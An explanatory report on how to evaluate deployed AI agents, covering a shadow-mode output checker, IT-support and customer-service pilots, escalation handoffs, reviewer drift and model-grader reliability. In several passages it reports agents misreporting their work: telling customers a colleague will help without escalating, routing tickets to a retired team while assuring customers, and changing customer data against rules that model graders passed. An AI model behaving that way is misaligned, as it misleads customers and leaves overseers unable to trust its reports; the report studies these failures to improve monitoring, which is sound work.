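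The checker ran in shadow mode before its findings could affect quality scores or trigger alerts. The assistant it checked was not in shadow mode and sent its messages to the owner as usual. The test therefore provides direct evidence about the checker and only indirect evidence about the assistant.

On its first production run, on 29 June, the checker raised a false alarm. Its rule against repeated filler had fired on a star-rating field shared by about ten sources, although repetition is normal in that field. Wu fixed it the same day by making the rule require a minimum amount of descriptive text. Shadow mode clearly succeeded here, because the false alarm would otherwise have come back every day and lowered the quality scores.

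The checker raised no alarms in the 26 days from 30 June to 25 July. If the days were independent, the 95% upper bound on the daily alarm rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/26), or about 10.9%, which is equivalent to about 40 false alarms a year. The true bound is probably higher, because the same jobs produced text in the same formats each morning, so the days weren't fully independent. The clean period is good evidence that Wu had fixed the star-rating problem, which would have recurred daily, but weak evidence about rarer false alarms.

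After the checker went live, it raised no alarms on the 12 days in the first formal analysis or in 56 later daily records. Pooling all 94 records gives a bound of about 3% a day, but Wu added a sixth rule during the later period, so the records do not all come from the same version of the checker.

If a checker raises no alarms, the output may have been clean or the checker may have missed faults. Wu therefore leaves the checker's live precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) undefined instead of calling it 100%.

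Other evidence suggests that the checker misses a lot. It caught all six old examples in an offline test, but Wu had designed the rules around those incidents. It caught none of four fabrications of kinds the rules didn't cover, though with so few cases, the true catch rate for such fabrications could be as high as 53%. In normal service, the language model can't fill gaps in the rules, because it reads a text only after a rule has fired. The checker also couldn't have caught 16 of 24 past incidents, because they left nothing in the output for it to read.

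At least one silent failure was under way during the clean period. For about five months, two jobs saved notes that contained only a stray piece of a command, and reported success each time. Wu found 327 of these notes in late September. The checker did not scan them, so it could not flag them directly, although they fed into the nightly digests. The checker also read only the last section from any source that ran more than once a day. In August, after the checker had gone live, the owner noticed two false source labels in a digest that it had passed.

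A different detector in the same daily job raised false alarms on 6 and 9 July, during the clean period. The 26 clean days therefore apply only to the output checker, not to the whole monitoring job.

Wu set the conditions for going live before looking at the shadow data, which is a sensible protection against wishful thinking. The checker had to have no recurring false alarms left unfixed, cost almost nothing on clean days, and have either caught a real fault or raised no alarms. However, a checker that had stopped working altogether would have met all three conditions. A better condition would require it to catch a few faults deliberately planted in the live files. A person should also read a random sample of the output it passes.

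Moving the checker from shadow to live use brought faults that the shadow period could not have exposed. Just before the change, Wu discovered that the checker's launch program never loaded the setting that switched it to live mode, so the checker would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely. On the first live day, an audit found that the software prepared the request for a quality score before the checker added its findings. The findings therefore had no effect on the score, although the report said they did.

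## An IT support agent and the route from agent to human staff

Wu's assistant had one owner, who read its messages and noticed most of its failures. An agent in a large company has to pass difficult cases to a support team, and a case can get lost in the handoff. VIGIL, an IT support agent from Amazon, did well in a pilot, but the pilot revealed very little about this handoff.

*VIGIL* (Ahuja, Kordjazi and colleagues, 2026) describes an IT support agent used for ten weeks on 100 company computers. An employee typed in a problem, and the agent ran diagnostic tools, looked up help articles and past cases, and attempted a repair. Fixed rules allowed some commands to run immediately, required the employee's consent for others, and blocked others entirely, such as formatting the disk.

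Amazon ran VIGIL as a live pilot rather than in shadow mode. Employees were told to try the agent first for problems they would otherwise have taken to human support, and it changed settings on their computers. No support engineer worked on the same problems in parallel, so the researchers compared VIGIL with a store of more than 60,000 past cases.

### Sixty matched sessions

The pilot recorded 153 sessions. For each session, software searched the store for similar cases, and a language model then judged whether each case matched the session. This produced 826 matches covering only 60 sessions (39%).

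The matching probably favoured VIGIL. The language model received VIGIL's final answer and the engineer's solution, with instructions to compare causes and repairs as well as problems. If VIGIL misdiagnosed a fault, its answer would look less like any past solution, and the session would be more likely to drop out of the comparison. Matching on the employee's description alone would have avoided this.

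VIGIL took a median of 36.5 seconds to reach a diagnosis. Nobody had timed the engineers' diagnoses, only their whole contacts with employees, which lasted a median of 26.5 minutes. Ahuja and colleagues assumed that 10% of this time, about 160 seconds, was active diagnostic work, and so claimed that VIGIL is at least four times faster. The assumption seems cautious, since the two would be equally fast only if diagnosis took 2.3% of the contact. The claim of 39% fewer "interaction rounds" is weaker, because it compares 11 internal steps by the agent with 18 conversational turns between an employee and an engineer.

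The estimate that 82% of cases could be resolved without staff came from another language model, which read each session and rated its confidence that VIGIL's guidance would work. It rated its confidence as high in 39% of cases and medium in 43%. The instructions defined medium as "likely to help but may need follow-up", and some of that follow-up would presumably fall to staff. Ahuja and colleagues do not report checking whether the problems went away or whether the employees later rang the help desk. They give the 82% as a share of the 60 matched cases, but no whole number of cases out of 60 rounds to 39%, so the percentages must be based on a different total, perhaps all 153 sessions.

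A shadow run would have allowed a fairer comparison. When an employee contacted the help desk, VIGIL could have run its read-only diagnostics on the same computer and recorded a proposed repair, while the engineer worked without seeing it. The shadow run would not have tested the repairs, because VIGIL checks the computer after each change before choosing the next step.

### Failed calls and escalations

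VIGIL made 1,586 tool calls, about 10.4 per session, of which 95.3% succeeded and about 75 failed. If failures were independent, a typical session would have about a 61% chance of having none (0.953^10.4), so roughly four sessions in ten would contain a failed call.

The real share of sessions affected is probably lower, because one cause can break several calls. Every online look-up fails on a computer that has lost its connection, and an agent without administrator rights may try three commands that all need them. If each affected session had five of the 75 failures, only 15 sessions, or one in ten, would be affected.

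A failed call also doesn't have to lead to an escalation. In one session, VIGIL ran 11 commands on a laptop that froze after waking from sleep. One command failed, but Ahuja and colleagues still present the session as a success. In another, an employee's headset microphone didn't work, and VIGIL couldn't restart the audio service because it lacked administrator rights. It ended the session by telling the employee to check the headset by hand, ask for administrator access or get a replacement from the company's IT vending machine. But the computer hadn't recognised the headset at all, so even a successful restart might not have helped. We therefore can't determine what caused the escalation from the tool log alone.

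In that case the employee had to take the problem further. Ahuja and colleagues don't report how many sessions ended this way or whether anyone in IT responded.

### The stages of an escalation

An escalation can fail at six stages:

| Stage | What can fail | What record would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent hands over a case it could finish, or keeps one it should hand over | Each escalation with its reason, plus a reviewed sample of the cases the agent kept |
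| Choice of recipient | The case goes to the wrong team, or to one that no longer exists | The team the agent chose, beside the team that finally closed the case |
| Transfer of context | The recipient doesn't learn what the customer wants or what the agent has tried | The handover message as sent, and any questions the recipient had to ask again |
| Acknowledgement | Nobody picks up the case | The time of sending, and the time a named person accepted |
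| Action | The person accepts the case but does too little, or repeats a step that failed | The recipient's own entries in the case |
| Return | The decision doesn't reach the agent or the customer | The decision, its time of arrival and the agent's next step |

Whether the agent should escalate a case depends on the cost of escalating and the cost of an error. Suppose a supervisor's time costs £4 per case and a wrong refund costs £40. If the agent has probability p of being right, acting alone has an expected cost of £40 × (1 − p), so escalating is cheaper when p is below 90%. In general, the threshold is 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error).

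Models don't reliably behave this way unless somebody trains or instructs them to. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models offline on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, and told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at 91%. Newer models will have different thresholds, but a firm that changes its model could suddenly change its staff's workload, even if accuracy stays the same.

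Sandbox scores for escalation can also be better than live results. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested a fraud triage agent at the bank NatWest with scripted trigger phrases. They report that over 90% of its handovers were necessary (precision) and that it made over 90% of the necessary ones (recall). Precision depends heavily on the share of cases that need a person. Suppose half of the test cases do and both scores are exactly 90%. The agent then hands over one in ten of the cases that don't need a person. In live work where only 3% of cases need a person, the same agent would hand over about 12% of all cases, and nearly four in five of those handovers would be unnecessary.

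Missed escalations are harder to count because someone has to review the cases the agent kept. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes a live outpatient trial in which a chatbot called in a nurse whenever it detected uncertainty. A later check found 40 uncertain or potentially harmful responses, six of which the system had failed to flag. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 6% to 30%.

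An agent may also promise a handover without making one. If it writes "a colleague will help you" but never calls the escalation tool, the customer waits and no escalation is logged. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Airbnb support assistant that can escalate only through a tool call with a reason code. It ran first in shadow mode, behind an older AI assistant rather than alongside staff, and then in a small live test. Responses offering a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, and responses transferring a customer who had asked for one fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, but the rate of actual handovers fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. A forecast of staff workload based on the escalation responses alone would have predicted a drop of more than half.

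Agents sometimes choose a destination themselves when the rules don't name one. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models each build a support agent from a simulated company's documents. The researchers then removed the rule naming the team that owned one type of request. The correct response was to leave the team blank or hand the case to a person. The agents built by six of the seven models failed every such ticket. They sent it to a team that appeared only in a retired note and assured the customer that the team had it.

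People misroute cases too, so an agent's error rate should be compared with theirs. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) covers conventional incident handling, without an AI support agent. Of the generative AI incidents that people detected, 14.3% moved between teams at least once, though some moved because the work needed several teams. A shadow run can measure misrouting quite well if it compares the agent's choice with the team that eventually solved the problem, since the team staff tried first may also have been wrong.

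*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent handing a case to a person send the original request word for word, what it has done and what failed, its reason for escalating with the evidence, a saved state from which work can resume, and suggested next steps. In the refund example, the supervisor would need the photograph of the lid and a note that the order database had returned no delivery date. Reviewers can check such a message for gaps during a shadow run, but a supervisor has to try using it to find out whether it works for someone busy.

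**Acknowledgement.** The clearest recent failure involves robotaxis, which are very different from office software but also ask people for help. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. They could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some responses. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 cars stalled, and Waymo later declined to tell city supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars. Waymo had found the confirmation procedure adequate in smaller outages, but this outage overwhelmed it by triggering too many requests at once.

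A log should therefore record when a person accepts a case, not just when the agent sends it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard, requires this for handovers between shifts, where tasks change hands only once the recipient accepts them. It also lets an agent attach a default answer to a question in case nobody replies in time. That works for a minor question about an order, but if the default were "refund", refunds would go out whenever too few staff were available to reply.

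*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a live experiment, run in August 2024 on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, that measured what staff did after taking over chats from an AI agent. Of the 11,069 supervised chats analysed, software escalated 44.1% because the request was beyond the agent and 8.6% because the customer seemed frustrated. Workers stepped in unprompted in another 12.3%, and the agent finished the remaining 35.0% alone.

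Frustrated customers tended to reach a person late in the chat. Workers then sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after technical escalations, and made less effort to find information or offer solutions. These chats lasted about 50% longer than similar ones that staff handled throughout (the paper's 40.8% is a change in the logarithm of duration), and ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when a chat seems impossible to rescue. But part of the gap may exist because some of these customers would have been unhappy even if a human had handled the whole chat. The researchers matched chats on how they began, but the software had picked out the escalated ones because they later went badly.

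Suppose a supervisor approves the kettle refund and pays it directly, but the agent never receives the decision. After an hour, the agent may treat the case as unanswered and escalate it again, or pay the refund a second time. None of these studies reports how often decisions fail to get back to the agent, or what share of escalations nobody answers.

### From an escalation rate to a number of staff

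The escalation rate matters most to the people who receive the cases. In a hypothetical company with 5,000 cases a day, each escalation takes 12 minutes of staff time and each person has 6 productive hours a day.

| | Sandbox pilot | Shadow run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Escalation rate | 3% | 8% |
| Escalations per day | 150 | 400 |
| Staff hours per day | 30 | 80 |
| People needed | 5 | about 14 |

The agent would probably still be worth having, since it finishes 4,600 cases a day without help. But the company might hire five people based on the sandbox result. They could answer 150 escalations a day, and the backlog would grow by 250 a day.

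Fourteen people would cover the hours of work but not keep waiting times short. If the 400 cases arrive at random over an eight-hour day, they keep ten people busy throughout. Fourteen people with six productive hours each provide an average of 10.5 at any moment, which leaves almost no slack. The standard queueing formula for call centres gives an average wait of about eight minutes with 11 people available and about one minute with 13. Keeping 13 available would take a team of about 18.

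The 12 minutes should count only active working time. On Taobao, the average chat lasted nearly eight minutes but took only about four minutes of a worker's active time, because workers handled around three chats at once. Using the full chat length would nearly double the estimate of staff needed.

### A staffed test queue

A strictly silent run logs the 400 escalations without sending them to supervisors, so the 8% would be the same even if no supervisor were available.

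One remedy is to send a sample of the escalations to a test queue with real staff. Each case goes through the live routing table and notification system, labelled as a test. The recipient accepts it, reads the agent's message and records a decision, which goes back to the agent. The gateway continues to block refunds and replies to customers. Someone else handles the real case as usual, without seeing the test.

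The usual recipients should staff the queue on their normal shifts, including Friday evening. If the project team answers instead, the test has the same flaw as the sandbox test. A random sample may also miss small teams, so every team in the routing table should receive at least a few cases.

Testing one escalation in ten would mean 40 cases and 8 staff hours a day, the work of one and a third people. Over 20 working days, that is 800 cases and 160 hours. If staff answered all 800, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the rate of unanswered escalations at just under 0.4%, provided the cases were independent. The company has to pay for these hours on top of normal staffing, or real customers will wait longer while staff work on duplicates. If recipients only accept each case and say whether they have enough information, at perhaps three minutes each, the test takes two staff hours a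 day but doesn't cover the action stage.

Staff may answer a case labelled as a test faster than a real one, or ignore it, and this bias is hard to remove. Forty cases spread over a day are also weak evidence of how the team would cope with 400. The company could send every escalation to the queue for one busy hour and watch how the waiting time grows. That would involve about 50 cases and take about 10 staff hours. Even this test would not reproduce an outage like the one in San Francisco, which could bring several hours' worth of requests in a few minutes.

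## Staff answers and reviewers as the measure of an agent

The staff who receive an agent's escalations usually supply its reference answers too. Some of these answers are wrong, and others are correct but rely on records that the agent can't open. One customer-support project found that reliance on such records was probably much more common than staff error.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a referral programme, in which customers earn a bonus for inviting friends. The company, T-Tech, tested the agent in a sandbox on recorded conversations and then live with real customers, with no shadow run in between. The agent can look up applications, offers and rules, but it can't change anything.

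### Correct replies that the agent could not check

Suppose a customer asks when a bonus will arrive, and a support worker checks an internal payment screen and correctly replies "Thursday". An agent without access to that screen could match the reply only by guessing. Training the agent to copy such replies teaches it to state dates it hasn't seen, and scoring it against them in a shadow run penalizes it for admitting that it doesn't know.

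The team measured the problem with a second AI agent, called Walker. It splits each staff reply into single factual claims and searches for each one in the support agent's knowledge base and the recorded customer data. It then labels the claim as supported, partly supported or not found, and notes the source. In one case, Walker found no source for a statement that a customer's status updates within 96 hours. An editor then added the rule to the knowledge base.

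Walker found full support for 74.8% of 8,680 claims. A reply often contains several claims, so only 54.8% of the 2,760 replies had no unresolved claims. Of the roughly 2,190 claims without full support, about 1,130 involved missing or unclear customer records, 580 involved gaps in the knowledge base, and 480 involved service rules, such as whether the company can reconsider a decision. Manual checks suggested that staff were wrong in at most about 5% of the examples inspected.

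These figures probably overstate the gaps, because the team tuned Walker to risk false alarms rather than miss gaps. In a test on 100 examples, 66% of its flags were correct and it caught 90% of the real gaps. If the same rates applied to all the claims, the true share without full support would be about 18% (25.2% × 0.66 / 0.90).

A company could run the same check on staff replies before scoring a shadow run. Engineers could use the unsupported claims as a list of records and rules to connect, and score the agent only on information it could access. At T-Tech, analysing the list took about a day, editing the knowledge base about five days and building the missing tools about a week.

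### Training on the supported claims

The team trained an openly available model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 4,270 recorded conversations. The model wrote eight answers to each conversation, and a model grader scored them. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The main part of the score was

p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

Here p is the share of the answer's claims that the agent's own look-ups support, and c is the share of the staff member's supported claims that the answer covers, adjusted for whether it meets the customer's need. An answer with no unsupported claims that covers half of the staff claims scores 1 × 0.65 = 0.65. An answer that covers all the staff claims but has support for only half of its own scores 0.5. Guessing "Thursday" lowers p and adds nothing to c. The full score also includes a small bonus for finding the right documents and penalties for breaking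 service rules or generating too much text.

Simpler scores worked less well on 500 other recorded conversations. When the team rewarded the agent only for covering supported staff claims, a model grader flagged 76.7% of its answers for unsupported statements or broken rules. A score that balanced support and coverage lowered this to 39.1% when it counted every staff claim and 32.5% when it counted only the supported ones. The final version lowered it to 8.6%. Leaving unsupported claims out of the balanced score also reduced the share of responses that addressed the customer's need, from 72.6% to 68.3%.

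The team also trained a version to imitate the structure and tone of staff replies. A model grader, given templates of good staff answers, rated this version above the final agent in 74.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. With real customers, though, it closed 78.6% of conversations without staff, compared with 84.4% for the final agent, so it left staff with more work.

### The live test against an older bot

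The main live test ran for eight days and compared the agent with the company's existing bot, not with human staff. The bot used fixed rules to sort each request into one of 20 scenarios, then looked up records or sent a prewritten reply. It closed 63.3% of conversations without staff, while the agent closed 80.8%. Closing a conversation doesn't necessarily mean the problem was solved, but the share of customers who came back within 48 hours was also lower with the agent, at 28.9% compared with 34.1% for the bot.

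Expert reviewers assessed 747 interactions and found at least one consultation error in 25.9% of the old bot's and 9.3% of the agent's. Most of the gap came from the old bot taking actions unrelated to the customer's needs, which it did in 17.1% of interactions, compared with 1.5% for the agent. These results are strong evidence that the agent was better than the bot, but they don't show whether it was better than staff, because nobody measured the staff's error rate in the same way.

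After launch, reviewers found errors in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or 12.07%. The increase from 9.3% may be due to chance or a different mix of requests rather than a decline in the agent's performance. If half of the 747 earlier interactions were the agent's, the 95% interval around 9.3% would run from about 7% to 13%. The 12.07% figure is the better guide to the agent's error rate in service. Most of these errors were probably minor, since a separate review of 722 conversation segments from the live test found critical errors in 0.7%.

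### How agreement can mislead

In a hypothetical example, an agent is right in 95% of cases and staff are right in 90%. Their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer, so they agree only when both are right, in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases. A manager who treated the staff answers as correct would put the agent's accuracy at 85.5%, almost ten points too low, and would score even a perfect agent at only 90%.

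Now suppose the policy document is out of date and misleads both the agent and staff. The agent is still right in 95% of cases and staff in 90%, but whenever the agent is wrong, staff give the same wrong answer.

| Share of all cases | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 85.5% | 90% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0% | 5% |
| Agent alone right | 9.5% | 5% |
| Staff alone right | 4.5% | 0% |
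| Both wrong, different answers | 0.5% | 0% |
| **Agreement** | **85.5%** | **95%** |
| **Disputes** | **14.5%** | **5%** |

If the agent and staff make independent errors, a supervisor who settles every dispute correctly will measure both accurately. The agent gains 9.5 points on top of the 85.5% of cases where the two agree, which brings it to its true 95%, and staff gain 4.5 points and reach their true 90%. If the errors are shared, the same procedure gives the agent 100% and staff 95%, because the supervisor never sees the cases in which both are wrong. The five-point difference between them is still correct, but both scores are five points too high.

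Medical researchers have long known about this problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that errors in the reference test can make a new test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the two tend to fail on the same patients. Resolving only the cases where the two tests disagree is called discrepancy analysis or discrepant resolution. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against this method because it produces biased estimates. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* also discusses its problems.

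Checking a random sample of the agreements as well can reveal shared errors, provided the supervisor doesn't rely on the same outdated policy. In the shared-error example, 5 of every 95 agreements are wrong. A supervisor who checked 100 of them would expect to find about five errors and would have less than a 1% chance of finding none.

An experiment with 51 secondary-school students may be a real example of shared errors. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked the students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an image classifier. The classifier was trained on labels from the same public collection that supplied the reference answers. Measured against those answers, its help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. An independent panel of one radiologist and two trainees considered only 27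 of the images clear enough to decide. On these, accuracy by the panel's answers rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. This is only modest evidence of shared errors, because the second comparison used fewer images and the panel members often disagreed.

### A stricter reviewer and a better agent

If staff answers are unreliable, an organisation can ask reviewers to grade the agent directly. But reviewers differ in how strict they are, so a change of reviewer can look like a change in the agent. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) show how large this effect can be by studying Zara, an agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Zara was in live use, so its failures affected real candidates.

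Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, using a checklist with nine categories, including delays, interruptions, sound quality and the structure of the conversation. Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on. A third reviewer scored part of one batch.

Zhang and Esposito treat each score as a sum:

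score = agent's quality in that batch + reviewer's severity + noise

Within a batch, the agent's quality is the same for both reviewers, so if their recordings were about equally difficult, the gap between their average scores measures the difference in severity. Reviewer A's scores then link the batches over time. Reviewer B scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A, a very large gap given that the agent's quality typically varied by about 0.20 between batches.

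In the 10 August batch, reviewer B scored 43% of the recordings, which lowered the batch average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34. The agent had improved by 0.48 since 9 May, when reviewer A was working alone, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 (the figures are rounded). Over the whole period, the raw trend was almost flat, while the adjusted scores rose by 0.53. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, also rose.

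One correction per reviewer would not be enough. Reviewer B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter on delays but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure, and he was more lenient about critical failures. The overall gap also varied between batches, from 0.53 to 0.90. The adjusted trend over several months is fairly convincing, much more so than the adjusted score of a single batch.

The method also can't detect a change in standards that all reviewers share. The largest jump in the adjusted scores, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, when the firm logged no new release of the agent. Zhang and Esposito suggest three possible causes, which are an unlogged change, an update by the model's supplier, and a different mix of candidates. Reviewer A may also have become more lenient, since the jump came just after she began sharing the work with a colleague.

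Unexplained movement like this limits how long a score remains useful. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer rule out a change in the score as large as the biggest it had seen around a release. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval of 1 to 21 weeks. Still, a shadow run that ended in June would be weak evidence for launching an agent in September, even if nobody had deliberately changed the agent.

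Support tickets gave a partial check that didn't depend on the reviewers. From May to mid-September, the number of tickets about interviews stayed roughly level while the firm's estimated number of interviews about doubled, so tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month. The ratio of interview tickets to tickets about technical issues fell by about 10% a month.

This supports the direction of the adjusted trend, but not its size. Many candidates never complain, and the firm was recruiting more of them through advertising and search engines, which may have changed how likely candidates were to complain. The ticket records also began on 4 May, too late to check the spring scores. They do not show that the evaluation programme caused the improvement, because the firm had no comparable agent without such a programme.

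### Checks on human reviewers

Reviewers should work independently and without knowing whose answer they are grading. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends that several clinicians apply the same criteria to the same cases without seeing one another's ratings or a model grader's score. It cites a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

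Blinding reviewers takes more than removing names from answers. T-Tech's reviewers weren't told which system had written each answer, but they may have recognized the old bot's prewritten replies. A simple test is to ask reviewers to guess the source of each answer and count how often they are right.

The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts also affects the result. T-Tech counted an error only if at least three of five reviewers chose the same category. If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle mistake, at least three of the five will notice it only 16% of the time, but at least one will 83% of the time. The three-reviewer rule works for counting clear errors, but a team looking for rare, dangerous ones should follow up every flag.

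Repeated cases show whether reviewers have changed. Zhang and Esposito advise giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer across all batches. Adding a few old recordings to each new batch without telling anyone would also help. Since the recordings are the same, higher scores would mean that the reviewers' standards have changed. This would reveal the shared drift that the interview study couldn't detect.

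If adjudicated cases reveal how often reviewers are wrong, the organisation can correct its accuracy figure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − a) / (s − a)

Here s is the share of right answers that reviewers accept, and a is the share of wrong answers they accept. If s is 95% and a is 20%, an agent that is right 95% of the time would appear to be right only 91.25% of the time. The formula recovers the true figure: (0.9125 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.95.

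The organisation should decide in advance who will settle disagreements between reviewers, and should keep the reviewers' original ratings. Some disagreements have no single right answer. For example, two clinicians can agree that a note omits an emergency instruction, which is a matter of fact, but reasonably differ on whether the note is complete enough. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest resolving disputes of fact and reporting the range of opinion on matters of judgement.

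Somebody should also check what reviewers see on their screens, because faults in the evaluation's infrastructure can look like the agent's errors. At T-Tech, the review software garbled currency symbols, and reviewers marked 139 of 1,025 answers as faulty for errors that the original replies did not contain. At micro1, a candidate who reconnected during an interview could start a second recording that overwrote the first, so reviewers may have blamed the agent for a fault in the recording.

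T-Tech found the garbled symbols while investigating disagreements between its reviewers and a model grader. Correcting 110 of the human labels raised kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, from 0.378 to 0.619. But all 110 corrections resolved disagreements in the grader's favour, so they could only raise kappa. The audit didn't cover answers that both the reviewers and the grader had passed, so it couldn't find any errors that both had missed.

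### Checks on model graders

Model graders can be consistent and still wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested one on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations. The grader gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%. Human reviewers identified 11 cases in which the agent had changed a customer's data against the rules. The grader passed at least 10 of them, and a stronger model passed 6.

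A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred. It had an advantage because the benchmark specified whether a change was needed. In a shadow run, the gateway's log would show which changes the agent proposed, but the staff's actions would be an imperfect guide to which were needed. The comparison takes almost no computation and should be run before any model grader reads the conversation.

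When failures are rare, a grader that passes everything gets a high agreement rate, like the agent that refunded every request. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many of the failures the grader caught and randomly checking the cases it passed, since a grader can't refer a problem it doesn't recognise.

If a team keeps whichever version of an agent a grader scores highest, it will tend to choose versions whose errors the grader overlooks. T-Tech used GPT-5.5 to grade answers both during training and in the offline tests, so the 8.6% error rate may be too low. Three other models also ranked the final agent above the team's earlier version, but the error rates they gave it ranged from 1.5% to 9.5%. The blinded human review is better evidence because it didn't depend on a model grader. But it wasn't fully independent of the training, because comments from T-Tech's quality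 assessors on 674 earlier answers had shaped the penalties in the final score.

A grader can also change when its supplier updates the model or somebody edits its instructions. Teams can detect this by having the grader regularly rescore a fixed set of cases that people have already labelled. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) tested this method in simulated monitoring runs with two real changes to a grader. The method identified a new model version in all 60 runs and correctly attributed the change to stricter instructions in 110 of 120. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing any replacement grader on such a set before it scores anything important.

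Fixed cases can't show how a grader will handle a new agent's answers. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) compared two customer-service agents whose true success rates differed by nine percentage points. One unchanged grader ranked the worse agent higher because it penalised a harmless habit of the better one. Correcting a grader with error rates measured on an older agent can make comparisons between versions less accurate, as it did in tests on coding agents, where the error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Human reviewers therefore need to label fresh answers from each version.

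For continuous monitoring, Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart of disagreements between clinicians and the grader. Hospitals already use such charts to monitor surgical results. Suppose clinicians normally disagree with the grader in 10% of checked cases, and a rise to 20% would be serious. The chart adds 0.85 for each disagreement, subtracts 0.15 for each agreement and never goes below zero. At the normal rate, the total tends to fall back towards zero. At 20%, it rises on average by about 5 points per 100 cases. The hospital would set the alarm level by weighing the risk of false alarms against the delay in detecting a real rise.

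This use of the charts is a proposal, and Abou Mrad and colleagues report no trial of it. They say their detailed requirements for reports on model graders are also proposals, which still need testing for feasibility and benefit. There is more evidence for the problems those requirements address, though much of it comes from recent preprints.

A change in the grader, the agent, the mix of patients or the clinicians' own standards could set off an alarm. If the grader's scores on the fixed cases have changed, the grader is the likely cause. If they haven't, clinicians should read the new disagreements. They might find, for example, that an AI note-taker has started to leave out follow-up instructions, which the grader's criteria don't cover.

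## Deciding whether an escalation came from the infrastructure or the model

Reviewers can tell that an agent escalated a refund it should have settled, but the transcript often doesn't show why. The cause might be an order database that returns blank dates or an agent that miscounts thirty days, and the shop needs to know which before it can choose between improving the database connection and improving the model.

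### Why the last error misleads

The last error in the log is often misleading about whether the infrastructure or the model caused an escalation. Suppose a database update renames the delivery-date field. The agent receives a blank date, decides that the customer has missed the returns deadline, and hands the resulting dispute to a supervisor. The log shows a poor decision and no error message, although the fault was in the data. Now suppose the agent copies an order number wrongly. The database returns "not found", and the agent escalates because it can't open the order. This log ends in a failed look-up, although the database worked properly.

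Many failures produce no error message, including about 75% of those in *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests of multi-agent systems. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a timing bug that silently dropped earlier turns of a conversation before they reached the model. The model answered correctly given what it received, but it would have seemed forgetful to the user. The cause can also lie far back in the log. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) warns that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50.

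Blaming the last step can still score well in tests that compare a diagnosis with a label. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), that rule matched the labelled step in 88% of one set of simulated airline cases and 96% of a set of retail cases. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, instead tested whether a diagnosis led to a repair. They took 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, restored each to the moment before a chosen step, replaced that action and let the same agent continue. When the model GPT-6.1 Sol could choose any step, its replacements raised the agent's success rate by 45.2 percentage points over unchanged replays. The gain fell to 28.1 points when it had to replace the last step.

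Asking a model to read the transcript and name the faulty step isn't reliable either. *Causal Agent Replay* (Jaineet Shah, 2026) cites a best accuracy of about 14% on a 2025 benchmark, and Huo and colleagues still call the best results modest. Better instructions may help a little. For example, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells the model to pick the earlier step if a later one only repeats or amplifies the same mistake. But the model is still judging from a finished transcript, and only a replay can test its answer.

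### Four explanations for an escalation

An escalation can come from an infrastructure fault or a model error, but it can also have two other causes. The policy may be missing or too unclear for anyone to settle the case from the written rules. Or the escalation may be correct because a person should decide the case even when the data, tools and rules are all in order, such as when a customer threatens to sue over a kettle.

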